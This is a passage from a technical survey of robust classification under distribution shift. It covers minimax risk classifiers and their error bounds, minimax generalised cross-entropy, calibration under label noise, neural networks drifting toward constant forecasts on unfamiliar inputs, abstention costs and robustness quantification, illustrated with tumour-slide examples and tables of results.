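Of these losses, only log loss makes it optimal for a forecaster who knows the probabilities p(y) to report them unchanged. Under the others, the best forecast is proportional to p(y)^(β/(β − 1)), which exaggerates the probabilities. If p is 0.9, the best forecast is 0.92 at β = 10, 0.988 at β = 2 and 1 at β = 1. To read the forecast as a frequency, one must first undo the exaggeration by raising each probability to the power (β − 1)/β and rescaling.

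### Minimax risk classifiers

Research on robust classifiers of this kind began at the zero-one end. Mazuelas, Zanoni and Pérez (2020) introduced minimax risk classifiers in *Minimax Classification with 0-1 Loss and Performance Guarantees*, for problems with finitely many possible inputs. Mazuelas, Romero and Grünwald (2023) extended them to general inputs in *Minimax Risk Classifiers with 0-1 Loss*. The uncertainty set is

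U = {P : |E_P[f(x, y)] − τ| ≤ λ},

where f is a list of features computed from an input and a label, τ contains their training averages, and λ contains a margin of error for each. The classifier is the rule, possibly randomised, with the smallest worst-case error over U.

Suppose 60% of the training slides show a tumour and 40% are healthy. Slides with a tumour and large nuclei make up 45% of the total, and healthy slides with large nuclei make up 5%. These four shares are the feature averages, each with a margin of 0.02. The natural rule predicts "tumour" when the nuclei are large and "no tumour" otherwise. It misses the 15% of slides that have a tumour and small nuclei and raises a false alarm on the 5% that are healthy with large nuclei, so its training error is 0.20.

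In the worst case, 62% of slides show a tumour but only 43% show one with large nuclei, so the rule misses the tumour on 19% of slides. False alarms rise to 7% of slides, which makes the worst-case error 0.26. No other rule can guarantee a lower error, because this rule is also the best response to that worst distribution. If the tumour rate were the only feature, the lowest error a rule could guarantee would be 0.42.

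In general, the classifier gives each label a score θ·f(x, y), and training finds the coefficients θ by solving a convex problem. The problem's minimum value is the worst-case error, so training also gives an error bound without a separate test set. The margins enter the problem as a penalty λ·|θ|. In the example, three coefficients have size 1 and the fourth is zero, so the penalty is 3 × 0.02 = 0.06, which is the difference between 0.20 and 0.26. A feature whose average is poorly known gets a large penalty, and training may set its coefficient to zero.

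### When the bound holds

The bound holds if U contains the distribution in use. When there is no shift, the 2020 paper gives margins for which U contains that distribution with any chosen confidence. For four features that range from 0 to 1, the margin at 95% confidence is 0.05 with 1,000 training slides and 0.02 with about 6,300.

Some earlier methods also required every distribution in U to have exactly the training inputs. The true distribution then lies outside U for any finite sample, because new patients have slides that are not in the training set. Mazuelas and colleagues show that these methods amount to standard training with a particular substitute loss, so their worst-case value is not a guarantee for new cases.

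If some averages fall outside their margins in use, the error can exceed the bound by at most the sum of each excess multiplied by the size of its coefficient. Suppose only 38% of the second hospital's slides show a tumour with large nuclei, which is 0.05 below the bottom of the margin. The coefficient is 1, so the bound rises from 0.26 to 0.31. Someone who can say how far a new stain might move each average can therefore calculate a bound for the new hospital, or train with wider margins.

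The bound covers a classifier that draws its label at random from the predicted probabilities. Always choosing the most probable label instead at most doubles the error, because that choice is wrong only when the true label has a probability of one half or less, and then the randomised classifier errs at least half the time.

### Measured errors and bounds

Mazuelas and colleagues tested the classifiers on ten small standard datasets, using 20 random splits into training and test cases. The table compares five of the classifiers with a support vector machine tuned by cross-validation.

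| Dataset | Support vector machine | Minimax, label drawn at random | Minimax, top label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haberman | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Heart | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Diabetes | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Ion | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| QSAR | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.12 |

The top-label version was within one percentage point of the support vector machine on all ten datasets. Drawing the label at random never gave a lower error than predicting the top label, and usually gave a higher one. The data were split at random, so there was no distribution shift under which drawing the label at random could have helped.

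The bounds typically differed from the measured errors by about 0.05 for the randomised version and 0.1 for the top label. They were approximate because the margins were 0.3 standard errors wide, and an estimated average falls that close to the truth only about a quarter of the time. Mazuelas and colleagues explain that margins wide enough for a guarantee are often much larger than the errors in the averages, and can make the classifier worse. They suggest training with narrow margins and then computing a separate bound with wide ones.

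Training minimax risk classifiers was slow on large datasets until recently. The training problem has one constraint for each pairing of a training case with a non-empty set of labels. With ten labels there are 1,023 such sets, so 50,000 cases produce more than 51 million constraints. In *Efficient Large-Scale Learning of Minimax Risk Classifiers*, Bondugula, Mazuelas and Pérez (2025) start with a few constraints and features, solve that smaller problem, add the omitted constraints and features that matter most, and repeat. To find the most violated constraint for a case, the algorithm sorts the labels by score and adds them one at a time, so it doesn't have to check every set.

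On MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, this reduced training time from about 50 hours to 42 minutes. Training on CIFAR-100, which has 100 kinds of image, took 27 hours, and the previous method could not finish it. Stopping early can make the reported worst-case error too low. When the algorithm uses all the features from the start, the shortfall is at most the largest remaining violation.

| Dataset | Number of labels | Measured error | Worst-case error from training |
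|---|---|---|---|
| Pulsar | 2 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| House16 | 2 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| Cats vs dogs | 2 | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| MNIST | 10 | 0.05 | 0.41 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.17 | 0.57 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0.55 | 0.66 |

The measured error stayed below the worst-case error on all 14 datasets in the study, but on MNIST the worst-case error was eight times the measured error. U contains every distribution with similar feature averages, and some of them are much harder to classify than real digits. A hospital that saw a worst-case error of 0.41 might reject a classifier that is right 95% of the time.

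### A convex problem for the losses in between

Some practitioners train neural networks with intermediate losses, under the name generalised cross-entropy. They convert the network's scores into probabilities with softmax, then apply the loss for their chosen β. The resulting loss is not convex in the scores for any finite β, and Bondugula and colleagues report that models trained this way tend to underfit complex data.

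Their minimax version starts from the worst-case problem instead. U again limits the feature averages, but every distribution in it must now have the true distribution of inputs. The adversary chooses only the label probabilities. If s_y is the score θ·f(x, y), the adversary's payoff from label y is the forecaster's loss plus s_y. The forecaster makes this payoff equal to the same number c for every label that gets a positive probability:

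β(1 − q_y^(1/β)) + s_y = c, or q_y = (1 + (s_y − c)/β)^β.

If the bracket is negative, the label gets probability zero. The constant c depends on the input and makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training then minimises

−θ·τ + λ·|θ| + (average of c over the inputs).

This is convex in θ, so training can't get stuck in a poor local minimum if the features are fixed. A deep network also learns its features, and that part of the problem is not convex.

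The formula for q_y is a link function, which turns scores into probabilities, and it depends on β. It approaches softmax as β grows. With two labels and β = 1, it gives the higher-scoring label probability (1 + d)/2 for a score gap d, as in the zero-one game under covariate shift. At β = 2, the square roots of the two probabilities must differ by d/2. A score gap of 0.6 therefore gives probabilities of 0.71 and 0.29, whose square roots are 0.84 and 0.54.

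| Score gap | β = 1 | β = 2 | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.95 |

With two labels, the forecast reaches certainty when the gap equals β. For most values of β, c has no direct formula, so the software finds it by bisection, which repeatedly halves an interval known to contain c.

### The forecast and the worst distribution

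Theorem 1 in *Minimax Generalized Cross-Entropy* relates the robust forecast to the distribution it guards against. The adversary's probability for label y is proportional to

q_y^((β − 1)/β).

For a score gap of 0.6, the adversary gives the higher-scoring label a probability of 0.50 at β = 1, 0.61 at β = 2 and 0.65 under log loss. The corresponding forecasts are 0.80, 0.71 and 0.65. As β falls, the forecast becomes more extreme and the adversary's distribution becomes more even.

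Under both log loss and zero-one loss, the robust forecast must be a best response to the adversary's worst-case distribution. Log loss is strictly proper, so the forecast must equal that distribution's probabilities. Under zero-one loss (β = 1), a best response never names a label that is less likely than another. The robust forecaster names several labels with positive probability, so those labels must be equally likely under the worst-case distribution, even if the forecast gives them unequal probabilities.

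For β = 1, Bondugula and colleagues also state that the worst distribution matches the forecast wherever the forecast is 0 or 1. The follow-up clinic is a counterexample. Its robust lottery gives "worse" a probability of 0, yet the worst distribution gives that outcome a probability of 0.133 and divides the rest evenly between the other two. This can't happen when β is above 1, because the slope of the loss is then infinite at q = 0, so the forecaster would always gain by giving a possible label a little probability.

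β also affects how confident the robust forecast is for the same worst case. Suppose the probability of a tumour is between 0.6 and 0.95. The worst case is 0.6 for every β, but the robust forecast is 0.60 under log loss, 0.69 at β = 2 and 0.81 at β = 1.4. At β = 1 the forecaster always names "tumour".

### How much one wrong label matters

Intermediate losses are popular mainly because they limit the damage from mislabelled training cases. Suppose a model gives a slide's recorded label a probability of 0.01, perhaps because the record is wrong. The slope of the loss with respect to the score gap measures how strongly this slide influences the model during training.

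| β | Pull with softmax | Pull with the minimax link |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| 1.4 | 0.04 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.91 |
| Log loss | 0.99 | 0.99 |

With softmax and a small β, the slide has almost no effect on training. This helps if the label is wrong, but it also slows learning from correctly labelled slides that are hard for the model, which probably explains some of the underfitting. The slide has a much larger effect in the minimax version, which should therefore learn faster but loses much of the protection against wrong labels.

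### Accuracy, calibration and label noise

Bondugula and colleagues trained deep networks on four image datasets, five times each. In some runs they replaced 20% or 40% of the training and validation labels at random but left the test labels correct. They chose β by validation from eight values between 1.05 and 11. Each cell below lists results for the minimax version, the softmax version and log loss, in that order.

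| Dataset | Accuracy (%), clean labels | Accuracy (%), 40% noise | Calibration error (%), 40% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 92.9 / 92.9 / 92.7 | 88.7 / 89.7 / 87.4 | 2.5 / 8.6 / 33.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 91.0 / 90.6 / 90.8 | 83.5 / 83.8 / 77.3 | 12.2 / 13.0 / 25.3 |
| SVHN | 95.0 / 94.7 / 93.5 | 92.9 / 92.8 / 90.9 | 4.0 / 5.3 / 32.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 64.4 / 64.8 / 64.7 | 52.7 / 51.4 / 42.3 | 23.5 / 37.2 / 6.1 |

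With clean labels, the choice of loss made little difference to accuracy. With 40% label noise, both intermediate versions beat log loss on every dataset, by about 10 points on CIFAR-100. The minimax version did not consistently beat the softmax version. It was one point worse on FashionMNIST and 1.3 points better on CIFAR-100. A convex method for β = 1 was less accurate than the minimax version in every reported comparison, and its calibration error was always above 50%, so its probabilities were useless as forecasts.

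The calibration results may partly reflect two errors that cancel. Suppose 40% of labels are wrong and spread evenly over nine alternatives. A model trained with log loss that learns these frequencies gives the true label a probability of about 0.6, which matches the noisy labels but is much too low for the clean test images. At β = 2, the loss's built-in exaggeration raises 0.6 to 0.95. On CIFAR-100, the log-loss model was right only 42% of the time, so lower probabilities matched its accuracy better.

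Results on four tabular datasets were also mixed. With clean labels, the minimax version was 90.6% accurate on the letter data, compared with 86.6% for softmax and 87.6% for log loss. On the adult data, all three reached 85.7% accuracy, but the minimax version's calibration error was 7.9%, compared with 0.8% for log loss.

Bondugula and colleagues also compared the two intermediate versions on WebVision and Clothing-1M, two large collections of web images with naturally occurring label errors. The minimax version was more accurate on both, and the softmax version underfitted badly on WebVision. In this comparison they used only β = 1.4, the default suggested for the softmax version.

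In theory, the worst-case value at any β is also an upper bound on the randomised error rate, because the loss is never below 1 − q. The bound tightens as β approaches 1. In the image experiments, however, the bound is not guaranteed to hold for new images, because the margins were a few hundred times smaller than the standard errors of the feature averages and the networks learned their features from the same data.

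Random label noise is a kind of distribution shift, since the training labels follow different probabilities from the test labels, but it is not covariate shift. The uncertainty set fixes the distribution of inputs, and the standard benchmarks did not deliberately change the images between training and testing, so the experiments don't test how intermediate losses perform with a new mix of patients or a rare stain. The link function would extend easily to covariate shift by multiplying the scores by the density ratio, as in the covariate-shift games. A score gap of 3 at a ratio of 0.1 would then give a forecast of 0.61 at β = 2, between the 0.57 of log loss and the 0.65 of zero-one loss, but Bondugula and colleagues did not test this.

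## How standard classifiers behave on shifted data

Robust forecasts improve most on the standard forecast when the standard forecast is badly overconfident. Suppose there are two labels, and a model predicts the correct one on 60% of the second hospital's slides. The table shows the model's losses if it assigns the same probability to its predicted label on every slide.

| Probability given to the named label | Log loss (nats) | Error |
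|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 2.76 | 0.4 |
| 0.99 | 1.85 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.4 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.4 |
| 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.4 |

A forecast of 0.5 for every slide has a log loss of 0.69. Switching to it would save about 2.07 nats in the top row and almost nothing at a confidence of 0.7, although the error is the same in every row. The gain from a robust method under log loss therefore depends on how confident ordinary networks are about unfamiliar inputs.

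### A drift towards one forecast

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that neural networks' forecasts moved towards a constant as inputs became less like the training data. This constant was close to the one with the smallest average training loss. Many researchers instead expect networks to be confidently wrong on such inputs.

The experiments used networks trained on eight datasets and tested on shifted data. The shifts included corrupted photographs, sketches of objects that appeared in training only as photographs, new subtypes of animals, skin images from patients in other countries, and product reviews by new customers. The review test used only reviews the model misclassified, to make the shift larger, so it doesn't show how the model performs on a typical new review.

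To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, the researchers trained a simple classifier to tell its inputs from training inputs. The score is the average probability that this classifier gives to "test set" on the test inputs. It is 0.5 if the two sets look the same and 1 if the classifier separates them perfectly. For models trained with log loss, the researchers also computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the forecasts and the best constant forecast. This divergence generally fell as the score rose, for both image and text networks.

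The score is imperfect because a test set that contains only one common kind of training image would get a high one, even though the network handles such images well.

### How the loss sets the constant

Suppose 70% of training cases have label 1. The best constant forecast for label 1 is 0.7 under log loss, because log loss is strictly proper. Under randomised zero-one loss it is 1, because always predicting the majority label gives the fewest errors. It is 0.84 under the intermediate loss with β = 2. A network that reverted to its best constant would therefore give cautious forecasts under log loss and certain ones under zero-one loss.

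Kang and colleagues tested log loss, squared error, and a loss for forecasting a normal distribution, but not zero-one loss. Under squared error, the best constant prediction is the average label. Networks trained with the normal-distribution loss predicted a wider spread on unfamiliar inputs, which rules out the simple explanation that all of a network's outputs shrink towards zero.

The constant is the minimax forecast if the label frequencies stay the same but their relationship to the inputs could be anything, as in the example of the doctor who ignored a patient's address. If the frequencies can change, it can be far from robust. For example, a network trained on slides of which 90% show a tumour would revert to a tumour probability of 0.9, while robust bias-aware prediction would revert to 0.5.

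### Why forecasts drift

Each layer of a network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and usually adds constants called biases. Kang and colleagues found that the weights respond mainly to a few directions shared by the training inputs. Unfamiliar inputs align less with those directions, so their signal shrinks as it passes through the later layers, and the biases increasingly determine the output. When the researchers set the signal at a late layer to zero, the output was close to the best constant forecast.

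In a simplified model, 70% of training slides show a tumour. The score for "tumour" minus the score for "no tumour" equals a bias of ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85 plus a signal that is positive for tumour slides and negative for healthy ones.

| Size of the signal | Forecast of tumour, tumour slide | Forecast of tumour, healthy slide |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.59 |
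| 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

As the signal fades, the forecasts become less confident, which limits the log loss from a mistake. But the same drift can add errors under zero-one loss, because the model also classifies healthy slides as tumours once the signal drops below 0.85.

*Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (2024) reports that the biases push networks towards the best constant forecast early in training. Kang and colleagues also analysed a simplified deep network mathematically and found that its final bias depends only on the labels of the training cases closest to the decision boundary. The bias therefore gives approximately the right constant only if those cases have roughly the same mix of labels as the whole training set.

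The researchers describe two exceptions. When they altered images of digits to fool a network, its forecasts moved away from the constant and its internal signals grew. The second exception involved a network that estimates age from photographs of faces. Blurring the photographs moved its forecasts toward the constant, as usual, but adding speckled noise raised the predicted age and moved the forecasts away from the constant. They suspect the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

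### Networks that stay too confident

Earlier studies had found lower confidence as well as overconfidence on shifted data. Hendrycks and Gimpel observed that classifiers tend to give lower top probabilities to unfamiliar inputs. According to *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026), Ovadia and colleagues showed in 2019 that calibration gets worse under shift even where accuracy is partly preserved, and Wiles and colleagues found that larger models and more pretraining data tend to improve both calibration and accuracy.

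These findings are compatible, because a network can become less confident and still be overconfident if its accuracy falls faster than its confidence. Suppose a model was right 99% of the time with forecasts of 0.99, and is now right 60% of the time with forecasts of 0.9. Its forecasts have moved towards 0.5, but its log loss of 0.98 is still worse than the 0.69 it would get by always forecasting 0.5.

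A theoretical result by Hein and colleagues is stronger evidence of overconfidence. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, explain that networks with a common activation function, ReLU, are linear in each of many regions, and the outermost regions extend forever. The scores can therefore keep growing with distance from the training data, and confidence can get arbitrarily close to 1. In one of their examples, a small network with a similar activation function was trained on y = x² for x between −3 and 3. At x = 200 it predicted about 1,100 instead of 40,000.

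Rocha and colleagues agree that predictions drift towards a constant, but only in some networks. They attribute the drift to high-dimensional inputs, normalisation layers that keep internal signals bounded, and softmax outputs, which lie between 0 and 1. A regression network with few inputs, no normalisation and an unbounded output diverges instead. They add that reverting to a constant may in some respects be more dangerous than diverging, because people are less likely to question a plausible middling number than an absurd one.

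Softmax doesn't prevent overconfidence, since its forecasts can get arbitrarily close to 1. With two labels, if the wrong label's score exceeds the right label's by d, the log loss is ln(1 + eᵈ). For large d, this grows almost exactly as fast as d, while the zero-one loss stays at 1. Normalisation can limit the log loss by bounding the gap. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (2025) uses a theory of very wide networks to show that one normalisation step keeps a trained network's output bounded at any distance from the data. If the gap can't exceed 5, the log loss can't exceed 5.01 nats, but the forecast for the wrong label can still reach 0.993.

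Kang and colleagues saw the signal shrink in networks with and without normalisation, so normalisation doesn't seem to be necessary for the drift. Their mathematical analysis covers only inputs of limited size, while Hein and colleagues' result concerns inputs arbitrarily far from the training data. A corrupted photograph is unfamiliar, but its pixel values stay within the usual range, which may be why the two groups found such different behaviour.

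### Recent measurements

Much of the recent evidence comes from language models. The preregistered study *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found that the models' confidence exceeded their accuracy on average. The models were most overconfident on hard tests and were underconfident on easy ones. A shift towards harder cases would therefore probably make such a model overconfident, while a shift towards easier ones could make it underconfident.

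Accuracy is a poor guide to the quality of a model's probabilities. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested the stated confidence of 15 leading language models. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several with reasonable accuracy had a worse Brier score than a calibrated random baseline. *Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) similarly reports models whose confidence stays high on several benchmarks where their answers are often wrong.

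Those comparisons mostly cover differences in difficulty and subject matter rather than shift itself. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) fits its confidence estimates on some languages or tasks and tests them on others. When the language changed, the models' token probabilities had a calibration error of 0.14 and a Brier score of 0.17, compared with 0.08 and 0.14 for the paper's method. But when the mathematics tasks changed, one variant of the method that was well calibrated without a shift did worse than the raw token probabilities. Recalibrating on old data can therefore make a model's forecasts worse after a shift.

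*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) still describes the calibration of image classifiers under shift as largely under-studied. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) tests a new training method on two sets of corrupted images and reports lower calibration error than most alternatives at every level of corruption.

Calibration error can be low even when a forecast is useless. To compute it, researchers group cases by the model's confidence and average the gaps between confidence and accuracy. Suppose a network has reverted completely to forecasting 0.7 for every case, and 70% of the new cases still have label 1. Its calibration error is zero, although it ignores its inputs. Its log loss is 0.611 nats, and a forecaster who could still use the inputs would have a lower loss. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), which studies language models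 that judge other models' answers, uses log loss and the Brier score as its main measures for this reason.

### A price for abstaining

Under zero-one loss alone, forecasts of 0.99 and 0.7 for the same label are equally good. The difference matters if the model can abstain for a fixed loss a, for example by sending a slide to a pathologist. If the model predicts a label that has probability q, its expected loss is 1 − q, so it should abstain when q is below 1 − a.

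If referring a slide incurs a loss of 0.2 and an error incurs a loss of 1, the model should name a label only when its forecast is above 0.8. The model that is right on 60% of slides would label every slide if its forecasts were 0.9, for an average loss of 0.4. If its forecasts were 0.7, it would refer every slide, for a loss of 0.2. Overconfidence would therefore double the average loss, even though only errors and referrals count. Truncating forecasts at 0.999 wouldn't help, because the truncated forecasts would still be above the threshold.

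Abstaining also changes the minimax choice when the tumour rate p is uncertain.

| Range for p | Robust choice without abstaining | Worst-case cost | Robust choice at a price of 0.2 | Worst-case cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 to 0.95 | name "tumour" | 0.15 | name "tumour" | 0.15 |
| 0.6 to 0.95 | name "tumour" | 0.4 | abstain | 0.2 |
| 0.4 to 0.95 | toss a fair coin | 0.5 | abstain | 0.2 |

When a classifier cannot abstain, caution lowers its worst-case error only if the range of p includes values on both sides of one half. The option to abstain at a loss of 0.2 makes caution helpful whenever p could fall below 0.8. Abstaining also replaces the fair coin, which has a higher expected loss of 0.5. For the range 0.4 to 0.95, abstaining instead of naming "tumour" increases the expected loss by 0.1 if p stays at 0.9 and reduces it by 0.4 in the worst case, whereas the coin increases it by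 0.4 and reduces it by 0.1.

Kang and colleagues tested whether the drift towards a constant could make a model abstain automatically. A right label earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 4, and abstaining earned nothing. This is equivalent to a loss of 0.2 for abstaining, on a scale where a right label has a loss of 0 and a wrong one has a loss of 1. They trained one model with squared error to predict the reward for each action. With ten equally common labels, the best constant prediction for naming any label is 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5, so a model that reverts to its constants will abstain. They compared this model with a standard classifier trained to pick the best action. Abstaining is never the best action when the true label is known, as it is in training, so the classifier never learned to abstain.

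On four image datasets, the reward model and the classifier received similar rewards on familiar data. As the shift grew, the reward model abstained more often, and its lead over the classifier widened. Its reward was fairly close to that of a benchmark that used labelled data from the shifted distribution to calibrate its probabilities, then abstained when its confidence was below the best threshold.

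The comparison leaves out an obvious alternative, a standard classifier that abstains whenever its top probability is below 0.8, without calibration on shifted data. It would also abstain if it reverted to giving each of ten labels a probability of 0.1. If 90% of training cases had the same label, both models would keep naming that label after reverting, because doing so has an average reward of 0.9 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.5 at the training frequencies. If the label's share fell to 40%, naming it would lose an average of 2 points per case.

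A fixed penalty for each referral also assumes that someone can handle every referred case. If the pathologists can read only 100 slides a day, the hospital needs to know which 100 predictions are least reliable, so only the order of the confidence scores matters. A method can improve this order without being the best calibrated. In one comparison in *CALIBER* (2026), which tested a large language model on questions unlike the training data, a rival method had lower calibration error, but CALIBER was substantially better at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

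Ranking cases by their distance from the training data can mislead about uncertainty. Rocha and colleagues tested models on an artificial wave-like function whose exact rule, once found, determines the answers to 56.3% of the distant queries. Ensembles of neural networks were confidently wrong on those queries, while distance-based measures assigned them the highest uncertainty.

### How much change would flip the label?

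Another way to rank predictions is by the smallest change to the learned distribution that would change the predicted label. *Robustness quantification* (Detavernier and De Bock, 2025) uses this as a measure of reliability. Unlike minimax prediction, it doesn't require the user to choose the size of an uncertainty set. With two labels, the measure is the smallest size at which the set contains a distribution that makes the other label at least as likely.

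Their method applies to classifiers that learn the joint probability of the inputs and the label. In the simplest version, an adversary replaces a share ε of the learned distribution with anything it likes. To flip a label, it does best to put the whole share on cases with the same inputs and the runner-up label. If Δ is the joint probability of the inputs and the predicted label minus that of the inputs and the runner-up, the label can change once

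(1 − ε)Δ = ε, or ε = Δ/(1 + Δ).

| Kind of slide | Share of training slides | Forecast of tumour | Smallest ε that flips the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common stain, large nuclei | 10% | 0.9 | 0.074 |
| Common stain, small nuclei | 10% | 0.6 | 0.020 |
| Rare stain | 1% | 0.9 | 0.008 |

The rare slide's label is much easier to flip than that of the common slide with large nuclei because the model has less evidence about rare slides, even though the two look equally reliable from their forecasts alone. It is even easier to flip than the label of the common slide with a forecast of only 0.6.

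The measure suits zero-one loss because it depends only on the label, which can stay right under shift even when the predicted probability becomes poor. If the true probability of a tumour falls from 0.9 to 0.6, "tumour" is still the right label, but the expected log loss of a 0.9 forecast roughly triples.

Detavernier and De Bock first tested the robustness measure on artificial data with a naive Bayes classifier, which assumes that the inputs are independent given the label. They compared it, and a local version that perturbs each part of the model separately, with standard uncertainty measures such as the entropy of the forecast. As the training set shrank or the shift grew, the uncertainty measures became worse at identifying reliable predictions, while the robustness measures were less affected.

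The results on real data are closer. In *Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification*, Detavernier and De Bock (2026) used 14 standard datasets, rejected the least reliable predictions one by one, and averaged the accuracy of the rest over all rejection rates. In the harder test, they trained on only 50 cases and corrupted each input value with 20% probability. The table compares the local measure with total uncertainty, which is the entropy of the average forecast of ten retrained classifiers.

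| Dataset | Ordinary data: uncertainty / robustness | Small, corrupted training set: uncertainty / robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.919 / 0.889 | 0.870 / 0.850 |
| Australian credit | 0.922 / 0.882 | 0.828 / 0.861 |
| Nursery | 0.978 / 0.981 | 0.758 / 0.794 |
| SPECT heart | 0.950 / 0.892 | 0.955 / 0.913 |
| Average of all 14 | 0.896 / 0.887 | 0.834 / 0.842 |

On ordinary data, local robustness was the best of eight measures on six datasets, but its average was about one point below that of total uncertainty. In the harder test, it was best on nine datasets and its average was nearly one point higher than that of total uncertainty. Local robustness therefore had a small advantage under shift in these tests. As in Khan's experiment, the inputs changed while the labels stayed the same, so this was not pure covariate shift.

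Detavernier and De Bock also combined robustness with an uncertainty measure by taking a weighted average of the two rankings. With naive Bayes and ordinary data, a combination was better than either measure alone on five datasets. It tied for best on five more, where all the weight was on uncertainty. They didn't report the combination's results under shift.

A later paper, *Local Robustness Quantification for Naive Bayes Classifiers and Generative Forests* (Detavernier and De Bock, 2026), allows other ways of perturbing the distribution and tests them on 11 datasets without a shift. When the best robustness measure was used to reject 90% of predictions, naive Bayes was 93.1% accurate on the rest, compared with 92.5% for the best uncertainty measure. For generative forests, a probabilistic version of random forests, the best uncertainty measure did better, at 91.7% compared with 90.5%. The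 researchers decline to name a best measure, but point out that theirs, unlike several of the uncertainty measures, doesn't require retraining the classifier. They have not yet extended the local measure to deep networks, so it is still unknown whether it would be useful for image classifiers whose predictions drift towards a constant.
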